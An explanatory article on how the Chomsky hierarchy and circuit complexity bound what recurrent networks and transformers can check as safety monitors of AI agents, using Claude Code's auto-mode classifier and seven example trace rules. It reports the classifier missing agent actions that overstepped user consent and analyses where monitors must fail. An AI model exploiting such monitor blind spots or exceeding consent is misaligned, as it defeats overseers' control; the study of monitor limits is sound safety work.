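# The Chomsky Hierarchy and the Limits of Neural Networks as Safety Monitors

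## Languages, machines and networks

The Chomsky hierarchy ranks sets of strings by the kind of machine needed to recognise them. It has four levels, whose machines differ in their memory. The lowest machine has only a fixed number of internal states; the highest is the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the ranking in the 1950s while asking what sort of grammar could produce the sentences of English. Computer scientists adopted it as a general measure of how much memory recognising a pattern requires. Fitch and Friederici (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, describe the theory around it as applicable to "virtually any rule-governed system".

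Developers now use neural networks to check whether the actions of other AI systems break rules. If the Chomsky hierarchy applies to these networks too, there may be rules they cannot apply without error, however well they are trained, because applying those rules requires a kind of memory the networks don't have.

One example is Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, in which a language model runs commands and edits files for a user. In its "auto mode", a second model checks each action before it runs, unless simpler permission rules have already allowed it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands the agent issues to other software), but not the agent's own prose. Its first stage outputs a single token (the unit of text that language models read and write), either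 "yes" to block the action or "no" to allow it. A second stage, which writes out some reasoning, runs only on actions that the first stage has flagged. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans since August 2026, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Much of what that classifier checks is a matter of judgement, such as whether a vague request covers a drastic action. Other rules are precise and concern the order of events. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives two from commerce and finance: do not ship a product until payment is confirmed, and do not process a transaction above 10,000 dollars without human authorisation. To tell whether a shipment breaks the first rule, a monitor needs some record of earlier events. The Chomsky hierarchy concerns how much a monitor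 must record and in what form.

### Rules as languages

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of those symbols, and a language is a set of strings over one alphabet. *Three Models for the Description of Language*, the 1956 paper by Chomsky that began the subject, uses "language" in this sense, for a finite or infinite set of strings of finite length, with no reference to meaning. A machine recognises a language if it accepts every string in the language and rejects every other string. A machine that accepts everything therefore does not recognise the language of compliant shipments, because it also accepts the non-compliant ones.

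For an agent, the symbols are kinds of event, such as *send*, *approve* or *revoke*, and a string is a trace, the sequence of events in the order the monitor receives them. A yes-or-no rule about the agent's history is equivalent to the set of traces that comply with it, and that set is a language. This approach is an old one in computer security. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* used automata (abstract machines, described below) to specify exactly the policies that a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run. Ferrando's *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) applies the approach to AI agents, treating a run as a finite sequence of events and a monitor as a state machine that changes state with each event and returns a verdict.

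Real events, however, must first be converted into symbols. A call to an email program contains an address, a subject and a body, and something has to reduce these to *send*. Alamdari and colleagues use a labelling function for this, which can itself be a language model. Mistakes can occur at this step, before memory matters. Ferrando points out that a model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence of approval. Anthropic found that its full two-stage pipeline missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user's consent covered it. The hierarchy describes what a machine must do with the symbols once it has them, so it has no bearing on such errors.

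### The four classes

A *finite-state machine* has a finite set of states $Q$, and a subset $F$ of them are accepting states. It starts in a state $q_0$ and reads a string of symbols from an alphabet $\Sigma$, one at a time. A transition function $\delta: Q \times \Sigma \to Q$ determines each move from only the present state and the symbol just read. The machine accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. The languages that such machines recognise are the finite-state, or regular, languages.

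Suppose one button switches a system between armed and disarmed, and the agent may act only while the system is disarmed. A machine with three states can check this: disarmed (the start), armed, and broken. The event *press* switches the machine between the first two. The event *act* leaves the machine in "disarmed" if it is there, but moves it from "armed" to "broken". Once in "broken", the machine stays there. On the trace *press, press, act*, the machine moves to "armed", returns to "disarmed", stays there, and accepts. On *press, act*, it ends in "broken" and rejects. The same three states are enough for a trace of three million events. *The Chomsky Hierarchy* (Hunter, 2020), an introduction for linguists, gives the core of this machine as an example, with two states that record whether a symbol has occurred an odd or an even number of times.

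A *pushdown machine* adds a stack to the states. The stack can grow without limit, but the machine has access only to the top item, which it can read, remove or cover with another. These machines recognise the context-free languages. (Strictly, the class belongs to pushdown machines that may also guess between several possible moves, and some context-free languages are out of reach for a pushdown machine that cannot guess. The rules discussed below do not need guessing.)

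The third level belongs to the *linear-bounded machine*, which has a tape as long as the input. It can move back and forth along the tape and read or overwrite any cell, so it no longer has to read stored items in an order set by when it stored them. Linear-bounded machines recognize exactly the context-sensitive languages.

A *Turing machine* is the same device with an unlimited tape, and the languages it recognises are called recursively enumerable. On a string outside the language, the machine may run forever instead of rejecting. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the set of strings that describe a Turing machine that eventually halts.

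Each class strictly contains the one below it. For example, every finite-state language is also context-free, because a pushdown machine can ignore its stack, but there are context-free languages that no finite-state machine recognises. The same holds at the two higher boundaries. Chomsky worked with grammars, finite sets of rewriting rules that generate strings, rather than with machines. In *On certain formal properties of grammars*, Chomsky (1959) showed that each successive restriction on the form of the rules yields a proper subset of the previous class of languages.

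The containment holds between classes, not between individual languages. The set of all strings over an alphabet is the largest language over that alphabet, yet a machine with a single state recognises it. A stricter rule therefore does not necessarily have a higher level. A rule's level depends on what a machine has to store to tell compliant traces from the rest. The classes separate languages only because strings have no maximum length. With a cap on length, every language becomes a finite list, and Chomsky remarked in 1956 that a list is a trivial finite-state grammar, though one too complex to be of much use.

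### Seven example rules

The table gives the lowest class that contains each rule. These classifications assume that the system in the toggle rule starts disarmed and that the credential in the custody rule starts with account 1. They also assume that the agent may not write before the first mode command and that revoked consent stays revoked. Stopping early, with tasks still open or a plan half done, does not violate any rule.

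| Rule | What it requires | Class | Legal trace | Illegal trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | The agent sends nothing after the user revokes consent | Finite-state | send, send, revoke | send, revoke, send |
| Mode | The agent writes only if the latest mode command said "read-write" | Finite-state | read-only, read-write, write | read-write, read-only, write |
| Toggle | One button flips the system between armed and disarmed; the agent acts only while it is disarmed | Finite-state | press, press, act | press, act |
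| Custody | A credential moves among five accounts by swaps; only its current holder signs | Finite-state | swap 1–3, swap 3–5, 5 signs | swap 1–3, swap 3–5, 3 signs |
| Approval | At no point have there been more releases than approvals | Context-free; one counter is enough | approve, approve, release, release | approve, release, release |
| Nesting | The agent closes delegated tasks of several kinds in the reverse of the order in which it opened them | Context-free; needs a stack | open A, open B, close B, close A | open A, open B, close A |
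| Plan | The agent's actions repeat the approved plan, item by item and in order | Context-sensitive | plan: read, copy, send; actions: read, copy, send | plan: read, copy, send; actions: read, send |

For each of the first four rules, one fact with a fixed number of possible values sums up everything relevant in the past: whether a revocation has occurred, what the latest mode command was, whether the number of presses is odd or even, and which of five accounts holds the credential. A revocation sets the fact permanently, a mode command overwrites it, a press reverses it, and a swap can move the credential to another account. The mode rule closely resembles a standard test for language models. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) uses strings of write, read and ignore instructions, each followed by a bit. The bit after every read must equal the bit after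 the most recent write. The mode command corresponds to the write instruction, and the agent's attempt to write a file corresponds to the read.

A finite-state machine cannot check the approval rule, because the number of unused approvals can grow without limit while the machine has a fixed number of states (the proof is covered under the limits of finite-state machines). Adding a single counter is enough. The machine adds one for each approval, subtracts one for each release, and rejects if the count falls below zero. A stack of identical tokens can serve as the counter, so the rule is context-free.

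Counting opened and closed tasks does not catch every violation of the nesting rule. In the illegal trace *open A, open B, close A*, the agent closes A while B, which it opened later, is still open. It never closes more tasks of either kind than it has opened, so one counter per kind would not detect the error. A pushdown machine detects it by putting each newly opened task on the stack and comparing each closing event with the top item. The most similar textbook languages are the Dyck languages, which consist of strings of correctly nested brackets.

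A stack doesn't help with the plan rule if there are at least two kinds of action. Once the machine has stored the plan, the last item is on top, but the first action has to match the first item, which is at the bottom. A linear-bounded machine can mark the first item of the plan, move along the tape to the first action, compare the two, mark the action, return for the second item, and so on. Reversing the list would make it easier to check. Hunter contrasts strings followed by their mirror image, which are context-free, with strings followed by an exact copy of themselves, which are not. Both patterns go back to Chomsky's 1956 paper, which used equal counts, mirror images and exact copies as its three examples of languages that no finite-state machine can recognize, and the approval, nesting and plan rules derive from these examples.

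### Two kinds of network

A *recurrent network* reads a string one symbol at a time, like the machines above. At each step, it computes a new state, a list of numbers $h$, from the old state and the current symbol. Ackerman and Cybenko (2020), in *A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages*, write this as $h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the symbol at step $t$. The function $f$ is the same at every step. Training sets the numbers inside it, called weights, which then stay fixed. Another function turns the final state into a verdict. Everything the network retains about earlier symbols must be in $h$.

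The *transformer*, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, carries no such state from one symbol to the next. It processes all positions of the string at once, in a fixed number of rounds called layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), describes the computation. The input layer turns each symbol into a vector and adds a second vector that encodes its position. In every later layer, each position first draws information from other positions, a step called attention, and then a small network transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the transformer converts the vector at one position, typically the final one, into a number between 0 and 1, and accepts the string if that number is at least one half.

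Attention is a kind of soft lookup. From its own vector each position $i$ computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ measures how well the query of the one matches the key of the other, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, with $d$ the length of these vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one,

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im})},$$

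and position $i$ receives the weighted average $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. In models that generate text, a mask limits each position to itself and earlier ones. To check the revocation rule, a layer could give *send* events a query that matches the key of *revoke* events. If an earlier *revoke* exists, most of the weight falls on it, and the average shows as much.

For a trace of $n$ events, a recurrent network performs $n$ successive steps, each building on the last. A transformer performs as many successive steps as it has layers, and a longer trace makes each layer wider but adds no layers. A transformer can get extra steps by writing intermediate text and reading it back, but the first stage of Anthropic's classifier answers with one token and no written reasoning, so it gets no extra steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta assume that a transformer, like a finite-state machine, can take inputs of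 any length, although deployed models have a large but fixed limit.

*Precision* is the number of bits in each number that the network computes with. It matters because a single number with unlimited digits could store an entire trace of any length, one digit per event. Ackerman and Cybenko note that even the simplest recurrent networks can emulate a Turing machine, but only under unrealistic assumptions such as infinite precision and unlimited computing time. Two more modest assumptions are common. Fixed precision means that the number of bits is constant, while log precision means that it grows as the logarithm of the input length. Log precision provides just enough bits to write down a position or a count, which takes about 10 bits for a trace of a thousand events and 20 for a million.

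The difference between fixed and log precision affects attention. If a position spreads its attention evenly over $n$ events, each gets a weight of $1/n$. With eight binary digits after the point, the smallest weight above zero is 1/256, so once $n$ exceeds 512 every weight rounds to zero, making the average zero. Kolaitis and Sengupta list this inability to attend evenly over long inputs as one drawback of fixed precision, and describe log precision as a common choice in the theory.

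### The inference from class to error

Theorists had long ago placed machines on the hierarchy, and Delétang and colleagues tried to do the same for neural architectures by experiment. If each architecture has a place on the hierarchy, an argument about monitors with four premises seems to follow.

1. A rule about an agent's actions is a language, namely the set of traces that comply with it.
2. That language has a class in the Chomsky hierarchy, the lowest one that contains it.
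3. A network of a given architecture and precision has a ceiling: a level of the hierarchy above which it recognises no language, whatever its weights.
4. To follow a rule exactly, a monitor must recognise the rule's language. So a network cannot exactly follow a rule whose class lies above its ceiling, and on some trace it will either miss a breach or flag a compliant action.

If a network could do no more than a finite-state machine, for example, then by this argument it could check the revocation, mode, toggle and custody rules but not the approval, nesting and plan rules.

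## Bounded memory and the finite-state ceiling

The third premise of this argument is a theorem for recurrent networks of fixed precision. Their ceiling is the lowest level of the hierarchy. The proof compares the number of situations that any machine must distinguish to follow a rule with the number that such a network can distinguish.

### Counting classes of history

Suppose a monitor for the approval rule reads *approve* in one session and *approve, approve, approve* in another, and two releases then follow in each. The releases make the first trace illegal but leave the second legal. If the monitor was in the same state after both sets of approvals, it will process the releases identically and give both traces the same verdict, so it will get one of them wrong. Under the toggle rule, one press and three presses both leave the system armed, and any continuation is either legal after both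 histories or illegal after both, so a monitor can safely treat them as the same.

In general, two histories $u$ and $v$ are equivalent for a language $L$ if they have the same legal continuations:

$$u \equiv_L v \quad\text{if, for every string } w,\quad uw \in L \Leftrightarrow vw \in L.$$

This relation sorts all possible histories into classes. In 1957 John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that a language is finite-state exactly when the number of classes is finite. The number of classes equals the number of states in the smallest finite-state machine that recognises the language.

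The proof starts from the fact that if a machine is in the same state after $u$ and after $v$, it is also in the same state after $uw$ and $vw$ for every $w$, and gives both the same verdict. Histories from different classes therefore need different states, so a machine with finitely many states can distinguish only finitely many classes. Conversely, if there are finitely many classes, they can be the states of a machine in which the event $a$ leads from the class of $u$ to the class of $ua$. The choice of $u$ within its class doesn't matter, because if $u$ and $v$ have the same legal continuations, so do $ua$ and $va$.

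In all seven example rules a violation is permanent, so the histories that contain one form a single class, "broken". For the approval rule, each of the other classes corresponds to a number of unused approvals. If one history leaves $a$ unused approvals and another leaves a smaller number $b$, then $b + 1$ releases are legal after the first history but not after the second. After at most $n$ events there can be anywhere from 0 to $n$ unused approvals, so there are $n + 2$ classes, including "broken".

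For the nesting rule, each class corresponds to a stack of open tasks. Two different stacks belong to different classes because, once the agent has closed tasks from the top down to the first difference, the next closing event is legal for one stack and illegal for the other. With $k$ kinds of task, there are $k^m$ stacks of depth $m$. For the plan rule, there are $k^m$ possible plans of $m$ items drawn from $k$ kinds of action, and carrying out any one of them is illegal if the monitor has just read a different plan of the same length.

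The table lists the counts. The last column gives the number of bits needed to record the class after up to 1,000 events, assuming four kinds of task or action.

| Rule | What the monitor must know about a legal history | Classes after up to $n$ events | Bits at $n$ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Whether the user has revoked consent | 3 | 2 |
| Mode | Whether the latest command permits writing | 3 | 2 |
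| Toggle | Whether the system is armed | 3 | 2 |
| Custody | Which of five accounts holds the credential | 6 | 3 |
| Approval | The number of unused approvals | $n + 2$ | 10 |
| Nesting | The stack of open tasks | about $k^n$ | about 2,000 |
| Plan | The items still to be carried out | about $k^n$ | about 2,000 |

At this length, the approval rule requires 10 bits of memory and the nesting rule about 2,000, although both are on the same level of the hierarchy. The toggle and approval rules are on different levels, but their memory requirements differ by 8 bits.

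### Why the containments are strict

With no limit on $n$, the approval rule has infinitely many classes, so no finite-state machine recognises it, although a pushdown machine does. The finite-state languages are therefore a strict subset of the context-free ones, which establishes the lowest boundary of the hierarchy. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) makes the same argument with the textbook language $a^nb^n$, the strings of some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s.

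The nesting rule and the plan rule have about the same number of classes, so counting classes does not settle the next boundary. The rules differ in the order in which the machine needs to read its memory. The usual example is $a^nb^nc^n$, which could represent a procedure with $n$ requests, then $n$ approvals, then $n$ releases. A stack can match the approvals against the requests, but as Merrill explains, each request can pair with only one later item. Once the machine has removed the requests from the stack to check the approvals, it has nothing left to check the releases against.

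The formal proof uses the pumping lemma, which holds for every context-free language. For each such language there is a length $p$ such that any legal string of at least $p$ symbols contains two pieces, not both empty and lying within a stretch of $p$ symbols, that one can repeat together any number of times without making the string illegal. In the string $a^pb^pc^p$, a stretch of $p$ symbols can't include both *a*s and *c*s, because $p$ *b*s lie between them. Repeating the two pieces therefore adds symbols of at most two kinds, so the three counts no longer match and the string becomes illegal. The language is therefore not context-free. The same argument works for the plan rule if one takes a plan of $p$ reads and $p$ sends together with its faithful execution, because a stretch of $p$ symbols can't include reads from both the plan and the execution, or sends from both.

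A linear-bounded machine recognises $a^nb^nc^n$ by crossing off one *a*, one *b* and one *c* on each pass along the tape. Two counters can also recognise it, which matters for neural networks. One counter goes up for each *a* and down for each *b*, and the other goes up for each *b* and down for each *c*.

### A recurrent network as a finite-state machine

In *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, Korsky and Berwick (2019) start with a recurrent network whose state consists of $d$ numbers, called units, each with $p$ bits. They convert it into a finite-state machine as follows.

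1. Each unit can hold at most $2^p$ different values, so $d$ units together can hold at most $(2^p)^d = 2^{dp}$ combinations of values.
2. Each combination $h$ becomes one state of the machine.
3. When the machine is in state $h$ and reads the event $x$, it moves to state $f(x, h)$, where $f$ is the network's own update function, rounding included.
4. The machine starts in the combination with which the network starts. Its accepting states are the combinations for which the network's output is "yes".

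The machine's state matches the network's values at the start, and the third step keeps them matched after every event. The two therefore accept the same strings.

The argument applies to any $f$, regardless of its depth or training, that is deterministic, is the same at every step and uses only the present event and the present state. So a network of this kind recognises only finite-state languages with at most $2^{dp}$ classes. It fails on the approval rule because it can't keep count of up to $2^{dp}$ approvals. The histories with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to $2^{dp}$ approvals outnumber its states by one, so at least two of them leave the network in the same state.

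Networks can also do anything that finite-state machines can. Korsky and Berwick show how to build a network for any given finite-state machine, with one unit for each pair of an event and a state. The toggle rule has two events and three states, so its network has six units. Exactly one unit is on at any time, and it records the last event and the current state. Suppose the system is armed and the user presses the button. The unit for "press, disarmed" receives 1 from the incoming event and 1 from the unit that is on, and the network subtracts 1 from the total, which leaves 1. Every other unit receives at most 1 and ends at 0. The custody rule has fifteen events (ten possible swaps and five possible signatures) and six states, so its network has 90 units.

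Recent work on other architectures assumes this ceiling. *Neural Computers* (2026) notes that any particular finite-precision recurrent network falls short of a Turing machine because its memory size is fixed, and that universality would require infinitely many possible memory states.

In practice this ceiling is very high. A network with 1,000 units of 16 bits, which is small by current standards, has 16,000 bits of state and up to $2^{16{,}000}$ states, a number with 4,817 digits. If an agent had received one approval every nanosecond since the Big Bang, the count would fit in 89 bits, or six of the 1,000 units. If nested tasks come in four kinds, recording the kind of each open task takes two bits, so 16,000 bits are enough for nesting to a depth of about 8,000.

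These figures are upper limits on what fits into the state, and a network also has to update the state correctly with the operations it has. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, worked out how far actual networks can get. They looked at correctly nested brackets of $k$ kinds with at most $m$ open at a time, which is a finite-state language because of the limit on depth. A network in their setting has to give every legal next symbol a probability above some threshold and every illegal one a probability below it, much as a monitor has to know which events would be legal next. Since there are $k^m$ stacks to keep apart, any recurrent method at all needs $2^{dp} \geq k^m$, and therefore

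$$d \geq \frac{m \log_2 k}{p}.$$

Hewitt and colleagues then gave explicit weights for a simple recurrent network that divides its $6m\lceil\log_2 k\rceil - 2m$ units into slots and uses them as a stack. For four kinds of bracket it needs $10m$ units, so 1,000 units can handle a depth of 100. That is much less than 8,000, but still far deeper than delegated tasks are likely to nest. The number of units grows linearly in $m$ and logarithmically in $k$, as in the lower bound, so no other design could reduce it by more than a constant factor.

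### Unlimited precision and unlimited time

*On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) appears to contradict this. It proves that recurrent networks with a fixed number of units can emulate a Turing machine, and that 1,058 units are enough for a universal one. The network represents the machine's tape as two stacks, one for each side of the reading head, and stores each stack in the digits of a single number $q$ between 0 and 1.

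In base 4, such a number has the digit 1 for each stored 0 and the digit 3 for each stored 1, starting with the top of the stack. Pushing a 0 replaces $q$ with $q/4 + 1/4$, and pushing a 1 replaces it with $q/4 + 3/4$. If the network pushes a 1 and then a 0 onto an empty stack, $q$ goes from 0 to 0.75 and then to 0.4375. To read the top item, the network computes $4q - 2$ and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1, which here correctly gives 0. To remove this 0, it computes $4q - 1$, which returns $q$ to 0.75. Such simple arithmetic can read the top item because the digits 0 and 2 never occur, which leaves a gap between numbers with different top items.

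Each push adds one base-4 digit, or two bits. A Turing machine's tape has no maximum length, so the network's precision must be unbounded too. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) calculated in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* that a 32-bit number runs out of room after about 15 such pushes. Siegelmann and Sontag also let the network keep running after the input ends, taking about four steps for each step of the simulated machine, until that machine halts. A monitor that returns a verdict after every event takes only one step per event.

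The 1992 theorem and the finite-state ceiling concern different devices. Siegelmann and Sontag pointed out that if each unit could output only 0 or 1, the network would be no more powerful than a finite automaton.

With unlimited precision, a network can recognise correctly nested brackets of any number of kinds even when it takes only one step per symbol. Korsky and Berwick do this with six units. Two hold the stack as the digits of a number, and the other four detect and record a mismatched bracket. But both constructions need exact digits, and Merrill argues in the 2021 notes that training is unlikely to find such solutions, because a slight change in the weights breaks them.

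### Networks that count

A subtler difficulty comes from the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent architecture with an extra memory vector whose entries are called cells. In a simple recurrent network, a squashing function confines every unit to values between −1 and 1 at each step. An LSTM updates each cell by

$$c_t = f_t \, c_{t-1} + i_t \, \tilde{c}_t,$$

where the network computes the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$, between 0 and 1, and the proposal $\tilde{c}_t$, between −1 and 1, from the current symbol and its previous output. Nothing confines $c_t$ itself. Weiss and colleagues showed that this makes the cell a counter. For the approval rule, the network sets both gates to 1 and the proposal to +1 for an approval and −1 for a release. For any other event it sets $f_t$ to 1 and $i_t$ to 0, and the count stays as it was.

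The GRU (gated recurrent unit), a popular simplification of the LSTM, can't count this way. A single gate mixes the old value with the proposed one, so the GRU can add something new only by shrinking what it already has, and the result always lies between −1 and 1. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a textbook treatment, calls the difference notable because people often regard the two architectures as equivalent. Weiss and colleagues found that simple networks can also count if ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged, replaces the squashing function.

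Korsky and Berwick's result is compatible with that of Weiss and colleagues because the two use "finite precision" differently. Korsky and Berwick proved that finite-precision ReLU networks are exactly as powerful as finite-state machines, using a number of bits that stays fixed however long the input is. Weiss and colleagues concluded that finite-precision ReLU networks can count without limit, which no finite-state machine can do, but their counters hold a whole number that grows with the input and so need log precision.

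Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, made this assumption explicit and analysed the networks in the limit of very large weights, where gates behave like switches. In this limit, each unit of a simple network is either −1 or 1, so $k$ units have at most $2^k$ combinations however long the input is. The network is therefore a finite-state machine, even though the definition would allow it more bits. GRUs are also finite-state. An LSTM cell, however, can reach two new values at every step, one above its previous maximum and one below its previous minimum. After $n$ steps, the number of possible values for one cell is proportional to $n$, and the number of combinations for $k$ cells is proportional to $n^k$.

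With truly fixed precision, the LSTM is a finite-state machine like the others, and its counter has a limit. In 16-bit half precision, a cell that goes up by one at a time gets stuck at 2,048, because the next representable number is 2,050. In 32-bit arithmetic this happens at 16,777,216. The thousand-unit network above could in principle count much further, but only by spreading the count across several units and carrying digits from one to the next.

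The log-precision LSTM is harder to place on the hierarchy. It can follow the approval rule and, with two counters, recognise $a^nb^nc^n$, which lies above the pushdown level. But it can't follow the nesting rule with two or more kinds of task, even though that rule is only at the pushdown level, because the $k^n$ possible stacks eventually outnumber any fixed power of $n$. For a thousand cells and two kinds of task, this happens once about 15,000 tasks are open. Weiss and colleagues note that counting languages cut across the Chomsky hierarchy in this way. The context-sensitive level is a ceiling for the log-precision LSTM in the literal sense of the third premise, but a developer could not infer from it which rules the network can follow.

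### The objection that all real inputs are finite

Every trace that a monitor will ever read is finite, and some length $N$ exceeds them all. Up to length $N$, each of the seven rules amounts to a finite list of traces, which a finite-state machine can recognize. A laptop is also a finite-state machine, because its memory is finite, yet we still say that it can match brackets. On this view, the upper levels of the hierarchy contain no languages that matter in practice, and no theorem about them can limit a real monitor.

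Linguists have had a similar dispute about human speech. In *Natural Languages and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Kornai argued that the sets of sentences of natural languages are finite-state, partly because brains have finitely many neurons, and derived explicit upper bounds on the number of states. *Finitary Models*, a chapter from the other side of the debate, grants that people speak and understand with bounded memory. But it treats describing a language and describing its users as separate tasks, and concludes that any device with bounded memory will show certain limitations when it uses a language that is not finite-state.

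The premises of the objection are true. If traces have a maximum length, some finite machine can always monitor them correctly, so the hierarchy alone can't show that a monitor is impossible. But the size of that machine can still matter a great deal, and so can whether anyone has to rebuild it when the maximum changes.

The toggle rule has more than $10^{209}$ legal traces of exactly 1,000 events, too many to list, but a three-state machine can recognize them all, and the same machine works for traces of 1,001 events. Replacing each rule with a finite list, as the objector does, hides the difference between the toggle rule and the plan rule, because both become long lists. The Myhill–Nerode count shows how the rules differ in the number of states they need. With a maximum trace length of $N$, the smallest machine for the toggle rule still has three states, while the approval rule needs about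 $N$ and the nesting rule needs a number that grows exponentially with $N$.

For the approval rule up to a million events, a table of states needs 1,000,002 entries, and doubling the maximum length doubles the table. A counter needs 20 bits and a short instruction for updating it, and doubling the maximum length adds one bit and leaves the instruction unchanged. Theorists call the counter a uniform solution because one description of fixed size works at every length, given enough memory to run it. In *Why It Might Pay To Assume That Languages Are Infinite*, Savitch proved more generally that, in a wide variety of cases, a finite language has a smaller description when treated as a sample from an infinite language. *Resolving the Infinitude Controversy* also treats the matter as a choice of method, and holds that deciding early whether to approach a large structure as finite or infinite has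 great heuristic value.

The construction by Hewitt and colleagues is a good example because its language really is finite-state. With four kinds of bracket and a depth of up to 100, a table would need more than $10^{60}$ states, but their network has 1,000 units and about a million weights. They arrived at those weights by treating the language as a stack with a maximum height, which nobody could have done by treating it as a table.

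Uniformity also matters for learning. Merrill's 2021 notes describe a trivial way to fit any finite set of labelled strings by building a finite-state machine with a separate state for every prefix of a string in the set. The machine classifies its examples perfectly, but it grows in proportion to the number of examples and doesn't generalise to new strings. A monitor that had learned the approval rule this way would have no basis for judging a trace even one event longer than those in its training data, whereas a monitor that had learned to count could judge longer traces, at least until its counter ran out.

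### Where the ceiling binds

The finite-state ceiling therefore has little practical effect on most of the example rules. The revocation, mode, toggle and custody rules are finite-state, so the ceiling doesn't exclude them at any trace length. The approval rule requires an unbounded count, but a network that uses its bits efficiently would run out of memory for the count only on traces far longer than any real one. Real traces are similarly unlikely to reach a depth of 8,000 open tasks.

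The plan rule is different, because plans can be long and contain many kinds of item. Suppose the plan is ordinary text and the agent must reproduce it exactly, token by token, from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Each token takes about 16.6 bits, so 16,000 bits of state can hold about 960 tokens. There are $10^{5{,}000}$ possible plans of 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, but the network has fewer than $10^{4{,}817}$ states. Some plans must therefore leave the network in the same state, so it can't check the execution of all of them exactly. Ten times as many units would raise the limit to about 9,600 tokens.

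This limit applies to a network that reads the trace once and keeps only a state of fixed size. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier event in its context. That record grows with the input, so the count of $2^{dp}$ states does not apply.

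## Fixed depth: why transformers do not sit at one level

A transformer's record of earlier events can be very large. Suppose the network has 40 layers, and each layer stores a key and a value for every event. If the key and the value each contain 1,000 numbers at 16 bits per number, the network stores 1.28 million bits per event.

A transformer is limited in how many successive steps it can take. A 40-layer network must produce its verdict in 40 steps however long the trace is, although it can process every event in parallel at each step. To find out which rules this limit prevents a transformer from checking, theorists compare transformers with circuits, whose depth is also the number of successive steps.

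### Circuits and their depth

A circuit takes a fixed number of input bits, passes them through gates, and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. A NOT gate reverses its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The *size* of a circuit is its number of gates, and its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same depth can work at once, so depth is the time the circuit needs with unlimited parallel hardware.

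A circuit can check the revocation rule by using one AND gate for each pair of positions to test for a *revoke* at the earlier position and a *send* at the later one. An OR gate combines the results, and a NOT gate turns "violation" into "legal". The circuit needs 499,500 AND gates for 1,000 events and far more for a million, but its depth is 3 in both cases.

Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a rule for traces of every length needs a *circuit family*, with one circuit for each length $n$. In the three classes of family that matter here, circuit size may grow only as a polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^4$.

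- **AC0** has constant depth and uses AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs.
- **TC0** is the same with majority gates added.
- **NC1** allows the depth to grow in proportion to $\log n$, but its AND and OR gates take only two inputs each.

Theorists usually also require *uniformity*, meaning that a simple procedure must produce the circuit for length $n$ when given $n$. Without this requirement, a family could have an unrelated circuit at every length, and it might be impossible to write the family down.

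Every AC0 family is also a TC0 family, and every TC0 family has an equivalent in NC1, because a logarithmic-depth tree of two-input gates can count the ones among $n$ bits. In the early 1980s Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved that AC0 can compute neither majority nor parity (whether the number of ones is odd), so AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0. Whether TC0 is strictly smaller than NC1 is a much harder question.

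### Turning a transformer into a circuit

Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the standard proof that a transformer can do no more than a constant-depth circuit. One builds a small circuit for each part of a layer and connects these circuits. For ordinary softmax attention with log precision, the proof can go as follows.

Most operations in a layer involve only a few numbers, for example multiplying one entry of a query by one entry of a key. If each number has $2\log_2 n$ bits, two numbers together have $4\log_2 n$ bits and therefore $2^{4\log_2 n} = n^4$ possible settings. A circuit can store the answer for every setting, using an AND gate for each setting and an OR gate for each bit of the answer. This works for any function of a fixed number of log-precision numbers. The circuit may be enormous, but its size is polynomial in $n$ and its depth is constant.

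1. Tables give the query, key and value at each position, and the score for each pair of positions.
2. For each position, the circuit finds the highest score by comparing all of them with each other, and subtracts it from the rest. This doesn't change the softmax weights, and it ensures that no exponential is larger than 1. Another table then gives the exponentials.
3. The weighted average requires two sums over all $n$ positions, one of the exponentials and one of the exponentials multiplied by the values. Here the circuit needs majority gates, because the number of terms grows with $n$.
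4. A table divides one sum by the other. More tables carry out the small network that transforms the vector at each position.

To add $n$ numbers in constant depth, the circuit can write each one as a row of tally marks and count the marks, with separate counts for positive and negative values. A number with $2\log_2 n$ bits needs at most $n^2$ marks, so there are at most $n^3$ marks to count. A majority gate can check whether there are at least $k$ marks if the circuit gives it extra inputs that are always 0 or always 1. To test for at least 700 ones among 1,000 bits, for example, it needs 398 extra zeros, because 700 is just over half of 1,398. With one such gate for every possible $k$, the circuit can find the exact total.

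If each layer takes 10 levels of gates, a 40-layer transformer becomes a circuit of depth 400, whether the trace has a hundred events or a billion. Log-precision transformers therefore recognise only languages in TC0.

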